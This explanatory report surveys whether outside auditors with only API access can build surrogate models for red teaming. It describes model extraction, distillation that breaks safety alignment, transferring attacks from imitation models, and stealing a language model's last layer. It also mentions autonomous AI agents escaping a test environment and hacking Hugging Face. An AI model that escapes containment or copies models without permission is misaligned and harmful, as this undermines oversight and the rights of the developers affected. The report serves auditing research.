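# Can Outside Auditors with Only API Access Build Copies of AI Models Good Enough for Red Teaming?

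## What an API-only auditor can see, and why build a copy

An AI audit is a structured examination of whether an AI system meets some standard of safety, fairness or reliability. Much of the work is red teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail, for instance by producing dangerous instructions or a confident falsehood. Auditors from outside the company that built the system usually reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send text to a model on the company's servers and receive text in return. They don't get a copy of the model itself. To work around this, an auditor can build or borrow a surrogate, a second model that the auditor fully controls. The auditor searches the surrogate for failures and uses them as a guide to where the audited model, called the target, may fail too.

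A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. As the model processes text, it computes intermediate values, called activations, and then a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Many of the strongest tests work directly on these numbers. An auditor with the weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output, and use them to guide a search for failures instead of guessing. An auditor can also check the activations for signs of lying that don't show in the text, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether it still has a harmful ability that it was trained to refuse to use.

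Whether outsiders can run such tests depends on what the developer releases. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a fully public training run, distinguishes three types of model. Customers can reach closed models, such as Claude Opus, Gemini and GPT Sol, only through an API. Open-weight models, such as Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek, make their weights available to users, and open-source models also have a public training process. Some research on alignment and on the inner workings of models needs the parameters themselves (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026), but the most capable models are closed.

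### Levels of access

The usual vocabulary comes from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use it to match each level of access to the tests it allows:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Test sets, manual attacks, search without gradients, attacks transferred from another model |
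| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | Search guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | Gradient-guided search, attacks on the activations, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |

Transferred attacks are in the top row because they need only replies from the target. The auditor computes the gradients on another model whose weights they have, and a surrogate can serve as that model.

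Sources use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" only for an investigator who holds a deployed system's logs and instructions but nothing from inside the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) applies the label to an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. The meaning of "black-box" varies too. The black-box access that Charnock and colleagues describe can include a model without safety training, its unedited reasoning, and a switch to turn off the safety filters. An API-only auditor in the strict sense has none of these and works with what a paying customer gets.

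An auditor with only API access often sees only the text a model returns. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) relied on that text alone, without weights, internal state or log-probabilities (the scores, on a logarithmic scale, that a model gives to possible next tokens). Some APIs reveal part of these scores. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained them from two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the other closed endpoints it tried either rejected the request or returned nothing usable. An outsider also cannot be sure that the system stays the same from one day to the next. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), nobody can observe through a closed API whether the weights, the developer's standing instructions to the model, or the routing of requests have changed.

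*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box API access and that grey-box and white-box access remained "highly limited". Access has stayed limited even after serious incidents. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Companies resist wider access, citing trade secrets and privacy.

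Goyal and colleagues also measured how far an auditor can make up for missing access with more queries or computing power, and found that it depended on the task. Queries and computing power mattered more than a view of the internals for estimating how differently a small classifier treats two groups. But a view of the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. An auditor who builds a surrogate is also trying to make up for missing access, using queries and computing power to get a substitute for the weights.

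### Three kinds of surrogate

Two terms describe how one model comes to resemble another. Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Model extraction is the recovery of a model's behaviour, or of some of its parameters, through queries, and distillation is the main way to recover behaviour. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, divide the work into writing queries, collecting replies and training the surrogate. In symbols, the auditor sends prompts x₁, …, x_N to the target T, where N cannot exceed the query budget B, and then looks for the surrogate S that makes the sum

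L(S(x₁), T(x₁)) + … + L(S(x_N), T(x_N))

as small as possible, where L measures how far the surrogate's reply is from the target's. The sum runs only over prompts that the auditor thought to send. On every other prompt the formula puts no constraint on S, and any resemblance there has to come from generalisation.

The simplest surrogate is an existing open-weight model, used unchanged in the hope that models built in similar ways fail in similar places. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used small open models to choose test questions for larger ones, in order to estimate the larger models' error rates from fewer labelled answers. With two very small surrogates, Phi-2 and Gemma-3 1B, this generally worked when the larger Llama models answered without worked examples in the prompt. When the Llama models had such examples and performed better, the surrogates' choice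 of questions was about as good as a random one, so a borrowed model can be too weak to be informative about a strong target.

A distilled surrogate also starts from an open-weight model, but the auditor then trains it on the target's replies. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) trained LLaMA-3 8B, the student, on replies from the medical model Meditron-7B, the teacher. On a large set of adversarial prompts, the student gave unsafe answers 65% of the time, compared with 49% for the teacher. Both models received the same prompts, so at least about a quarter of the student's failures were on prompts that the teacher answered safely.

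The remaining kind is a small model that a person can read, such as a formula, fitted to the target's outputs. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained transparent models to mimic proprietary risk scores, including COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They then compared each mimic with a transparent model trained on actual outcomes, and treated the differences as clues to how the proprietary score worked.

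In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke, using a tool that returned only predictions. The formulas it wrote had a median of 128 terms and accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs on average. It also found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs on models with a deliberately planted flaw, but it reported many other problems too. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check against the audited model, 60% failed the check. Most of those that failed described real but small steps in the model's output, but 15% of all the checked reports had no basis in the model. These clinical models take 25 inputs and return one number. A readable formula can cover that, or one narrow aspect of a chatbot's behaviour, but hardly a whole chatbot.

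### Search and confirm

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) carried out the full procedure on commercial translation services, where failures are easy to recognise. They could query the English-to-German systems of Google, Bing and Systran but saw only the translations. They submitted about 4.5 million English sentences from a public dataset and saved the German translations. They estimated that this cost as little as $10. They then trained imitation models on these sentence pairs. Each model scored within 0.6 points of the service it copied on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale.

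They then searched for inputs that the imitations would mistranslate in a chosen way. Because they had the imitations' weights, they could use gradients to estimate which word replacements would best produce the error, test the top candidates and repeat. One search changed "Save me it's over 100°F" to "Save me it's over 102°F", and the imitation translated the temperature as a mild 22°C. Finally, they sent the altered sentence to Google's live system, which made the same mistake.

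Most failures carried over less reliably. The researchers tried to turn one word of the translation into its opposite on 200 test sentences. They succeeded against the Google imitation on 175 of them (87.5%), and 22% of those successes, a little under 40, also worked on Google itself. The rate was 12% for Bing and 23% for Systran. Copying did help. Attacks developed on an ordinary translation model, not trained on Google's output, worked on Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks developed on the imitation.

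So roughly four in five of the failures found in the Google imitation were false alarms, but they did little harm. Exposing each one took a single query, compared with the millions used to build the copy. A chatbot takes somewhat more, because it can reply differently to the same prompt and the auditor has to run each prompt several times, but the number is still small. Failures that also appear in the target are evidence about the target itself, however poor the copy, though only about the version tested that day.

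Engineers have also used false alarms to improve surrogate models. Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, tested simulations of physical systems such as satellites. One simulation took about 84 minutes per run. Their program, ARIsTEO, fits a fast surrogate to some of the simulation's inputs and outputs, searches the surrogate for an input that violates a requirement, and runs that input on the original. If the violation is a false alarm, the program retrains the surrogate on that input and searches again. On five public models, it found 24% more violations than a leading tool that searched the originals directly, in 31% less time.

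None of this helps an auditor find failures that the target has and the surrogate lacks. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots and self-driving cars, notes that a failure in the stand-in may be an artefact of the stand-in, and that a scenario that looks safe there may still end in a severe failure of the real system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target has 100 distinct failures and its surrogate has 80, of which 20 are shared. An auditor who finds every failure in the surrogate and checks each one against the target will discard 60 false alarms and report 20 genuine failures. The auditor never checks the target's other 80 failures, and would get the same results if the target had only the 20 reported.

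### Five premises

The case for auditing through a surrogate rests on five claims, which can fail separately.

1. Queries are enough to copy the behaviour that matters to the audit.
2. Failures of the surrogate also occur in the target.
3. Failures of the target also occur in the surrogate.
4. The method finds more than the same effort spent on the target directly.
5. The auditor has permission to do it.

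Not every audit needs all five premises. An auditor who uses an open-weight model unchanged doesn't need premise 1 and relies instead on existing similarities between models. Premise 2 is a matter of degree. In the translation experiment, when the aim was to reverse a word, the surrogate's failure precision (the share of its failures that also occur in the target) was at most 23%, but the search was still productive because failures were so easy to confirm.

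Premise 3 concerns failure recall, the share of the target's failures that the surrogate also shows. Low recall is acceptable if the auditor only wants examples of failure to report to the developer. Certifying that a model is safe requires high recall, because a surrogate with low recall can show no failures even when the target has some.

The good record of surrogates in engineering is not enough to establish Premise 4 for chatbots. Parashar and colleagues found up to twice as many failures as competing methods with the same number of tests on the target, by using results from the target to correct the stand-in's signals as they went. But a test on a real engineering system can be slow, expensive or dangerous, as with the 84-minute satellite simulation, while a chatbot answers within seconds or minutes for a small fee. A surrogate of a chatbot is therefore worth building only if the auditor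 needs its gradients and activations, or if the developer limits how many queries an auditor may send. Building it also takes queries that the auditor could have used to look for failures in the target.

Premise 5 is independent of how well the method works. Zhao and colleagues describe extraction as an attack that aims to "illicitly replicate" a model, and an auditor would follow the same steps they list to distil a surrogate. To the developer, queries from someone copying a model to test it may look just like queries from someone copying it to sell it.

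## What it means for a surrogate to be faithful

Whether a surrogate is a good copy depends on what the copy is for. Someone who copies a model to sell it wants correct answers, while an auditor wants the target's mistakes. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, turned this difference into definitions that later papers still use. They wrote about classifiers, models that assign each input to a category. With T(x) and S(x) as before for the two models' answers to an input x, and y for the correct answer, someone copying T through queries can aim for:

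- task accuracy, which means making S(x) = y as often as possible;
- fidelity, which means making S(x) = T(x) as often as possible over inputs drawn from a stated distribution;
- functional equivalence, which means making S(x) = T(x) for every possible input.

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) distinguishes fidelity, which compares a copy's answers with the target's, from task accuracy, which compares them with the correct answers. The two conflict wherever the target is wrong. A copy that corrects the target's errors is more accurate but less faithful, and a red teamer can't use it to find those errors.

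A faithful copy of a model can also predict real outcomes poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network that accounted for 87% of the variation in people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula accounted for 92% of the variation in those predictions but only 67% of the variation in the costs. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78%. The small part of the network's behaviour that the copy missed included much of what made the network better than a simple formula.

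A functionally equivalent copy would suffice for an auditor, because it would have exactly the target's failures. But Jagielski and colleagues proved that extracting one can be infeasible even for tiny networks. They constructed networks that return zero on all but a very small fraction of inputs, so the only way to find the exceptions is to try inputs until one returns something else. If each input feature can take 256 values, as a pixel can, a two-layer network only 12 units wide can require around 4 billion queries. Even with both networks' weights, checking whether they are equivalent is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

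A fidelity score holds only for the inputs used to measure it. In the same paper, the researchers repeatedly trained copies of a target network that sorts small pictures of clothing into ten categories. They used the target's own training images, labelled by the target, and varied only the random elements of training. Fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures, 67.1% on pictures altered to fool the target, and 60.2% on random noise. Fixing the random elements raised fidelity to 73.6% on the altered pictures but barely raised it on the ordinary ones. Red teamers work mostly with inputs like the altered pictures, so a fidelity score measured on ordinary inputs will be too optimistic for their purposes.

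### Agreement when failures are rare

A high fidelity score can be worthless if the target seldom fails, even when the score is measured on the right inputs. Suppose an auditor has 100,000 prompts and the target fails on 100 of them, but the auditor doesn't know which. The table compares three hypothetical surrogates. A surrogate counts as agreeing with the target on a prompt if both fail or neither does.

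| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Surrogate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which the surrogate fails | 0 | 5,040 | 1 |
| Of these, prompts on which the target fails too | 0 | 60 | 1 |
| Agreement with the target | 99.9% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| Failure precision | undefined | 1.2% | 100% |
| Failure recall | 0% | 60% | 1% |

Surrogate A never fails. It agrees with the target on 99,900 prompts because the target almost never fails either, but it flags nothing for the auditor to check. Surrogate B is by far the most useful of the three, even though it disagrees with the target on 5,020 prompts (4,980 false alarms and 40 missed failures). An auditor who runs B's 5,040 flagged prompts on the target will find 60 real failures. Finding as many by testing prompts at random would take about 60,000 queries, since the target fails on only one prompt in a thousand. B's precision is only 1.2%, but that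 is 12 times the failure rate in the whole list, so the auditor needs about one-twelfth as many queries.

The saving shrinks once the auditor counts the queries needed to make B. If training took 50,000 queries, the total is 55,040, only 8% fewer than random testing needs. This assumes that the training queries reveal no failures. An auditor who draws them at random from the same list and reads the replies will find about 50 of the target's failures before training B. If the auditor reuses B on a second list of the same size and kind, that list would need only another 5,040 confirming queries, provided that the target had not changed.

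Precision and recall are both fidelity scores. Precision is agreement over the prompts on which the surrogate fails, and recall is agreement over those on which the target fails. The confirmation step already measures precision. Recall is much harder to measure, because the auditor first needs a sample of the target's failures from another source. In the example, collecting 20 failures by random testing would take about 20,000 queries. Using published reports would take fewer queries, but they over-represent failures that people find easily, and a surrogate may share those more often than the rest.

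Researchers who compare language models have met the same inflation and tried to correct for it. As Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out, two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree on at least 81% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. An existing measure, error consistency, subtracts this chance agreement:

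k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected share, c_exp, is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

On this scale surrogate A scores 0, as it should, but B and C both score about 0.02, although one leads to 60 failures and the other to only one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, count how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. That measure doesn't separate B from C either, because they score 60 out of 5,080 and 1 out of 100, or roughly 1% each. Any single number has to trade off minor false alarms against serious misses, so an auditor needs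 to report precision and recall separately.

An auditor also has to decide when two failures count as the same. Goel and colleagues object to error consistency because it treats two models as agreeing when both are wrong in different ways. Their measure compares the probabilities that the models give to each answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) considers only questions that both models get wrong. With three wrong options, models answering at random would match a third of the time, but two closely related Llama models matched 97% of the time. These measures suit multiple-choice tests. When the models are chatbots, one may answer a prompt with dangerous instructions and the other with an invented fact. Both have failed, but for an auditor looking for dangerous instructions, the second failure does not confirm the first.

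Tieman and Markou also correct for questions with a wrong answer that almost every model tends to choose. They subtract the agreement this produces because they want to know how alike two particular models are. This correction makes less sense for an audit, since a failure that every model shares is still a failure of the target. The choice of surrogate can matter a lot, since in their uncorrected figures for four example pairs of models answering GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the rate of shared wrong answers ran from 2% to 47%.

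### Same answers, different reasons

Auditors build surrogates partly to look inside them and learn what causes a failure. For that purpose, the two models must give the same answer for the same reasons. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this at Meta on eleven models from four families. They ran five open models on their own machines: four sizes of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1-8B. They used only APIs to reach GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models, whose weights are public but which the team treated as closed.

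Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 questions, each with a passage from Wikipedia, that a model answers with "true" or "false". The team needed a measure of how strongly a model leans towards one answer, and it had to be available through an API. A language model gives every possible next token t a raw score s(t), then converts the scores into probabilities. In logarithms,

log P(t) = s(t) − C

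where C depends on the scores of the whole vocabulary. An API that reveals log-probabilities for only the likeliest tokens doesn't reveal C, so an outsider cannot recover the raw scores. But C is the same for every token and drops out when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = s(true) − s(false)

The difference between the raw scores for "true" and "false" is the log-odds. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and "false" 0.1, the log-odds are log 8, or about 2.1. Each raw score is a weighted sum of the model's final activations, with fixed weights for each token, so the log-odds are also a weighted sum of those activations. The two probabilities from the API therefore give an outsider a small but exact measurement of the model's internal state.

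To find out what an answer rested on, the researchers deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured the log-odds again. The attribution of a sentence is the resulting change:

Δℓ = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence)

If the log-odds fall from 3.0 to 0.5 when a sentence disappears, that sentence has an attribution of 2.5 towards "true". A negative value means that the sentence pushed the model towards "false". The team did this for 27,516 sentences and defined two scores:

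Prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ of surrogate, ℓ of target)

Attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ of surrogate, Δℓ of target)

Here r² is the squared correlation, the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line relationship with the other's accounts for.

Across the 30 pairs of an open and a closed model, median prediction fidelity was 0.669 and median attribution fidelity was 0.404. Attribution fidelity fell to 0.130 when the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the shortfall, since repeated runs of the same models indicate that it would still have allowed scores above 0.9. Some of the agreement was trivial, because deleting the question itself moves any model away from its answer, whatever the passage contains. Attribution fidelity for the open and closed pairs was 0.365 when only sentences in the passage were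 counted, and this is the better estimate of how far the models relied on the same evidence.

Looking inside the surrogate helped less than one might expect. Researchers often study attention, which sets how much a model draws on each earlier token. The open models distributed their attention over the sentences in much the same way, with a median r² of 0.904. But an open model's attention accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions, or about 20% when only the size of each effect was considered. Chlenski and colleagues call this an access-validity inversion because attention, which can be measured only with access to the weights, was stable across models but uninformative about causes, while deleting sentences, which requires only an API, measured causes directly. Activations were more informative than attention. The amount they shifted in the surrogate when a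 passage sentence was deleted accounted for 42.5% of the variation in the size of that sentence's effect on another model. A separate claim is that similar internal representations may help predict which failures transfer.

The gap between the two scores turned out to depend on how one counts. In a revised version of the paper, the team separated the questions by their correct answer, with these medians for open and closed pairs:

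| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| "True", and both models correct | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| "False", and both models correct | 0.150 | 0.489 |

The gap nearly closes when the correct answer is held fixed, and it reverses on questions that both models get right. Two competent models both give "true" high log-odds when it is the correct answer and low log-odds when it isn't, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Most of the prediction fidelity over all questions therefore reflected both models knowing the answers, much as surrogate A's 99.9% reflected how rarely the target failed. The overall score can still help an auditor choose between surrogates, because the pairs that ranked high on it also ranked high on attribution fidelity (a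 rank correlation of 0.94).

The most relevant result for red teaming is that the surrogate was a useful guide to why the target failed only when it failed in the same way. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B as the surrogate and checked whether the passage sentence with the largest effect on its answer was also the most influential one for the target. In the third of questions where Qwen's answer depended most heavily on a single sentence, the two models' most influential sentences matched 82% of the time when GPT-4o was the target, against 29% by chance. On the remaining questions, they matched 47% of the time. The researchers then examined the wrong answers that each of the six closed models gave within that top third. The sentences matched 66–80% of the time where Qwen had given the same wrong answer, but only 40–49% of the time where Qwen had answered correctly.

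All of this evidence comes from classification tasks, in which a model picks from a few fixed labels. The team found broadly the same pattern on other such tasks, but chatbots mostly produce free text, which has no single pair of log-probabilities to subtract. The study also leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they expose no log-probabilities, so it cannot show how well an open model explains them. GPT-4.1 does expose some, but it often gave one label so much probability that the other didn't appear among the 19 tokens the API listed. The researchers therefore had to drop about a quarter of the deletions for pairs that included GPT-4.1, and these were the cases in which it favored one label most strongly.

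The scores also go out of date. Gemini gave identical results in five repeated runs, but these differed from the team's results from about two months earlier (a correlation of 0.925), because the service had changed since then.

### When a borrowed explanation is good enough

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Peking University, reached a much more favourable result. The researchers wanted to cut the cost of explaining a closed model's answers. The standard methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, alter an input in many ways, record the model's output each time, and fit a simple formula that shows which parts of the input mattered. At 1,000 altered versions per input, explaining 50 answers takes 50,000 queries, which the researchers priced at over $100 for GPT-4o. They instead ran the altered versions through a small open model and used its explanations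 as proxies for the closed model's.

They did not trust the proxy blindly. Before using it on a task, their program compares up to 50 pairs of explanations, one made from the proxy and one from the target. For each input it computes

d = q(proxy) − 0.9 × q(target)

where q is the share of altered versions for which the explanation correctly predicts the target's output. The proxy passes if the 95% confidence interval for the average of d lies entirely above zero, which means that its explanations are at least 90% as good as the target's own. The program then makes a second check on every input. If the two models give different answers, it discards the proxy's explanation and pays for one from the target.

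Proxies that passed the statistical test produced explanations with over 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own, at 9.5% of the cost. Of the proxies the test accepted, 98.9% met the standard. The explanations were also good enough for practical use. The researchers planted misleading examples in GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell below 80%, then removed the examples that an explanation marked as harmful. Accuracy recovered to 94.0% with the proxy's explanations and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% when they removed examples at random.

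These results are compatible with an attribution fidelity of 0.404 because the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues mostly tested whether an explanation predicts which label the target will choose after the input is changed. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether each deletion moves both models' log-odds by proportionate amounts. The label test is easier to pass. If 80% of the altered inputs leave the target's answer unchanged, an explanation that identifies no causes and always predicts "no change" scores 80%. The 90% figure is also relative to the target's own explanations, which are imperfect. On a set of school and college exam questions, explanations from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 predicted GPT-4o's answers 80.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for GPT-4o's own explanations, so the proxy's explanations were 92% as accurate.

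The studies also selected their inputs differently. The Meta team's main figures cover every question, including those on which the models disagree, while the proxy method uses only inputs on which they agree. This filter makes a large difference on hard questions. On high-school chemistry questions, Qwen's LIME explanations predicted GPT-4o's answers 59% of the time without the filter and 73% with it, compared with 80% for GPT-4o's own explanations. In the Meta study, attribution fidelity was also higher on a filtered set, rising from 0.404 over all BoolQ questions to 0.531 over those that both models answered correctly.

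A red teamer who confirms each failure on the target applies a similar filter. Once both models have failed in the same way on the same prompt, the cause identified in the surrogate has a fair chance of holding for the target, and the auditor can test it with a few more queries, for instance by deleting the suspect sentence. The filter cannot improve recall, because an auditor who searches only the surrogate won't find the prompts on which only the target fails. The proxy method handles such disagreements by going back to the target and running all 1,000 queries, but it can do so only because someone has already run the prompt on the target.

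## How much of a model can be copied through queries

An outsider can copy the simplest models exactly. A logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no predictions, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability P. With d inputs it has d + 1 unknown numbers, the weights w₁, …, w_d and b. Anyone who sees P can undo the last step:

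log(P / (1 − P)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

A logistic regression with d input features has d + 1 unknowns. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 queries with independent inputs are enough to solve for all of them. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied logistic regressions this way with 41 queries on average. They also copied models that they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, which sold predictions through an API. After 650 to 4,013 queries, the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. Some of these models were decision trees, which have no equation to solve, so the researchers used the precise confidence score in each reply to identify the branch that the input had reached.

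A neural network takes more queries. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with it on 94.3% of random inputs, and 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, raised this to 99.99%. Even if the method worked on language models, copying one with 8 billion parameters at the same rate would take 40 billion queries.

Tramèr and colleagues also found a case in which copying a model saved queries. An existing attack used a face-recognition model's confidence scores to reconstruct a recognisable face from its training data. Running the attack directly on the target took about 20,600 queries per person, or some 800,000 for all 40 people in the data. Copying the model first took 41,216 queries, after which the attack could run on the copy without querying the target again. Copying therefore saved no queries for one or two faces but reduced the total for all 40 about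 twentyfold.

### A copy limited by missing inputs

Tan and colleagues built an early surrogate for auditing risk scores without any queries, using public records that already contained the scores. To check the method, they tested it on a published formula for the risk that a person stopped by the police has a weapon. The formula gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. The copy recovered the three numbers exactly and gave no weight to anything else in the data. For a Chicago police score, the copy relied on the eight features that the police said they used and not on eight others, including race and sex.

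COMPAS, the proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, was much harder to copy. Neither a simple linear formula nor far more flexible models got the typical error much below 2 points on the 10-point scale. More training data hardly reduced the error, which was 2.1 with 1,000 people, 2.0 with the full set of just under 7,000, and 1.98 with another 3,000 added. The more likely problem was that COMPAS used information missing from the records. Where the copy predicted the score badly, a separate model tended to predict actual reoffending badly too, as one would expect if both lacked the same useful input. An auditor of a chatbot can face the same problem, because the chatbot's input also includes the developer's hidden instructions.

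### A blinded test with planted flaws

The stroke audit by Liu and Yang tested copying under much better conditions. They trained four kinds of model on data from a large clinical trial, each for two outcomes, which gave eight clean models. They then made three flawed versions of each by adding a function δ to the model's log-odds:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

The 24 flaws were of three kinds:

- An underestimated group: δ = −1 for patients who met two or three conditions, such as being over 75 with a particular symptom. This lowers a predicted risk of 50% to 27%.
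- A reversed risk factor: δ = −2(f(x) − f(x_ref)), where x_ref is the same patient with that factor set to a reference value. A factor that had raised the risk now lowers it by the same amount.
- An implausible step: δ = +1 or −1 above an arbitrary cut-off in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each without knowing which had flaws, and a program scored its reports by rules fixed in advance. Astra's formulas averaged 97.6% fidelity, slightly better than a shorter formula fitted by an analyst (95.9%). They were most faithful to the logistic regressions (99.5%) and least to the neural networks (94.1%). Access to the weights made little difference. On the two clean neural networks, fidelity was 95.1% with the weights and 94.7% with queries alone.

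GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 runs, a success rate of 96%, and listed it first in 68 of them. The three runs on each model always agreed, so this rate is effectively based on 24 models, and its 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. The one flaw GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest reversal. The main weakness was that 60% of reports failed the check, although the researchers had expected at most 10%. A longer list of problems did not indicate a flawed model, since runs on clean models reported 17.3 problems on average and runs on flawed models reported 10.0.

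A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The comparison favours the script, because its writers knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had to supply the medical knowledge itself, but its prompt also named the three kinds, so neither result shows how well such an audit would find an unexpected kind of flaw. The study also doesn't show that the surrogates led to the discovery of the flaws, because GPT-6 Astra could query the target throughout and returned its formula and its list of problems together.

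These models were easy to copy for reasons that don't apply to chatbots. Of their 25 inputs, 21 were yes-or-no questions, whereas a chatbot with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. The models answered each query with a single precise number, while a chatbot replies with text. Queries to the models were also free, but a chatbot's owner charges for every reply. A run made a median of 12 calls to its tool, and each call could return predictions for a whole array of invented patients.

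### One layer of a language model

Outsiders have recovered exact parameters from commercial language models, but only from the last layer. At its final step, a model multiplies h activations by a matrix W to get a raw score for each token in its vocabulary:

z(p) = W · g(p)

Here g(p) is the activations that prompt p produces, and z(p) is the list of scores. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W. The number h, called the model's width, is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more. Once an outsider has collected h independent lists, any further list is a combination of those, so the outsider can find h by counting how many lists it takes to reach that point. The outsider can also recover W from the lists, but only up to an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

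In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this method to five OpenAI models with the company's permission. For under $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed those widths and asked them not to publish the numbers. They did not extract the last layers of the two GPT-3.5 Turbo models, but estimated that the queries to do so would cost about $2,000 and $8,000.

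The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, it holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. In LLaMA 65B it holds 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath, because nonlinear steps separate them from the last layer. The methods that copy small networks exactly also fail on language models, partly because they rely on changing an input by tiny amounts, which is impossible when the input is a sequence of tokens. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows how to narrow the uncertainty about the last layer's weights, W, and how to detect a bottleneck in the layer below, but detecting a bottleneck reveals only that layer's shape, not its weights.

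The last layer alone is of little use to a red teamer. It shows how the final activations turn into scores, but not how a prompt produces those activations, so a red teamer cannot use it to predict which prompts will make the model fail. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the research, to block the attack or make it more expensive.

### Training on a chatbot's replies

An auditor who can't recover the weights can still train another model on the target's replies. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this on the ChatGPT of the time in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

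The results were very different on tests of knowledge. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, for two sizes of Meta's LLaMA. "Broad" copies were trained on the posted conversations, and "narrow" copies on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test.

| Model | Before copying | Broad copy | Narrow copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
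| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

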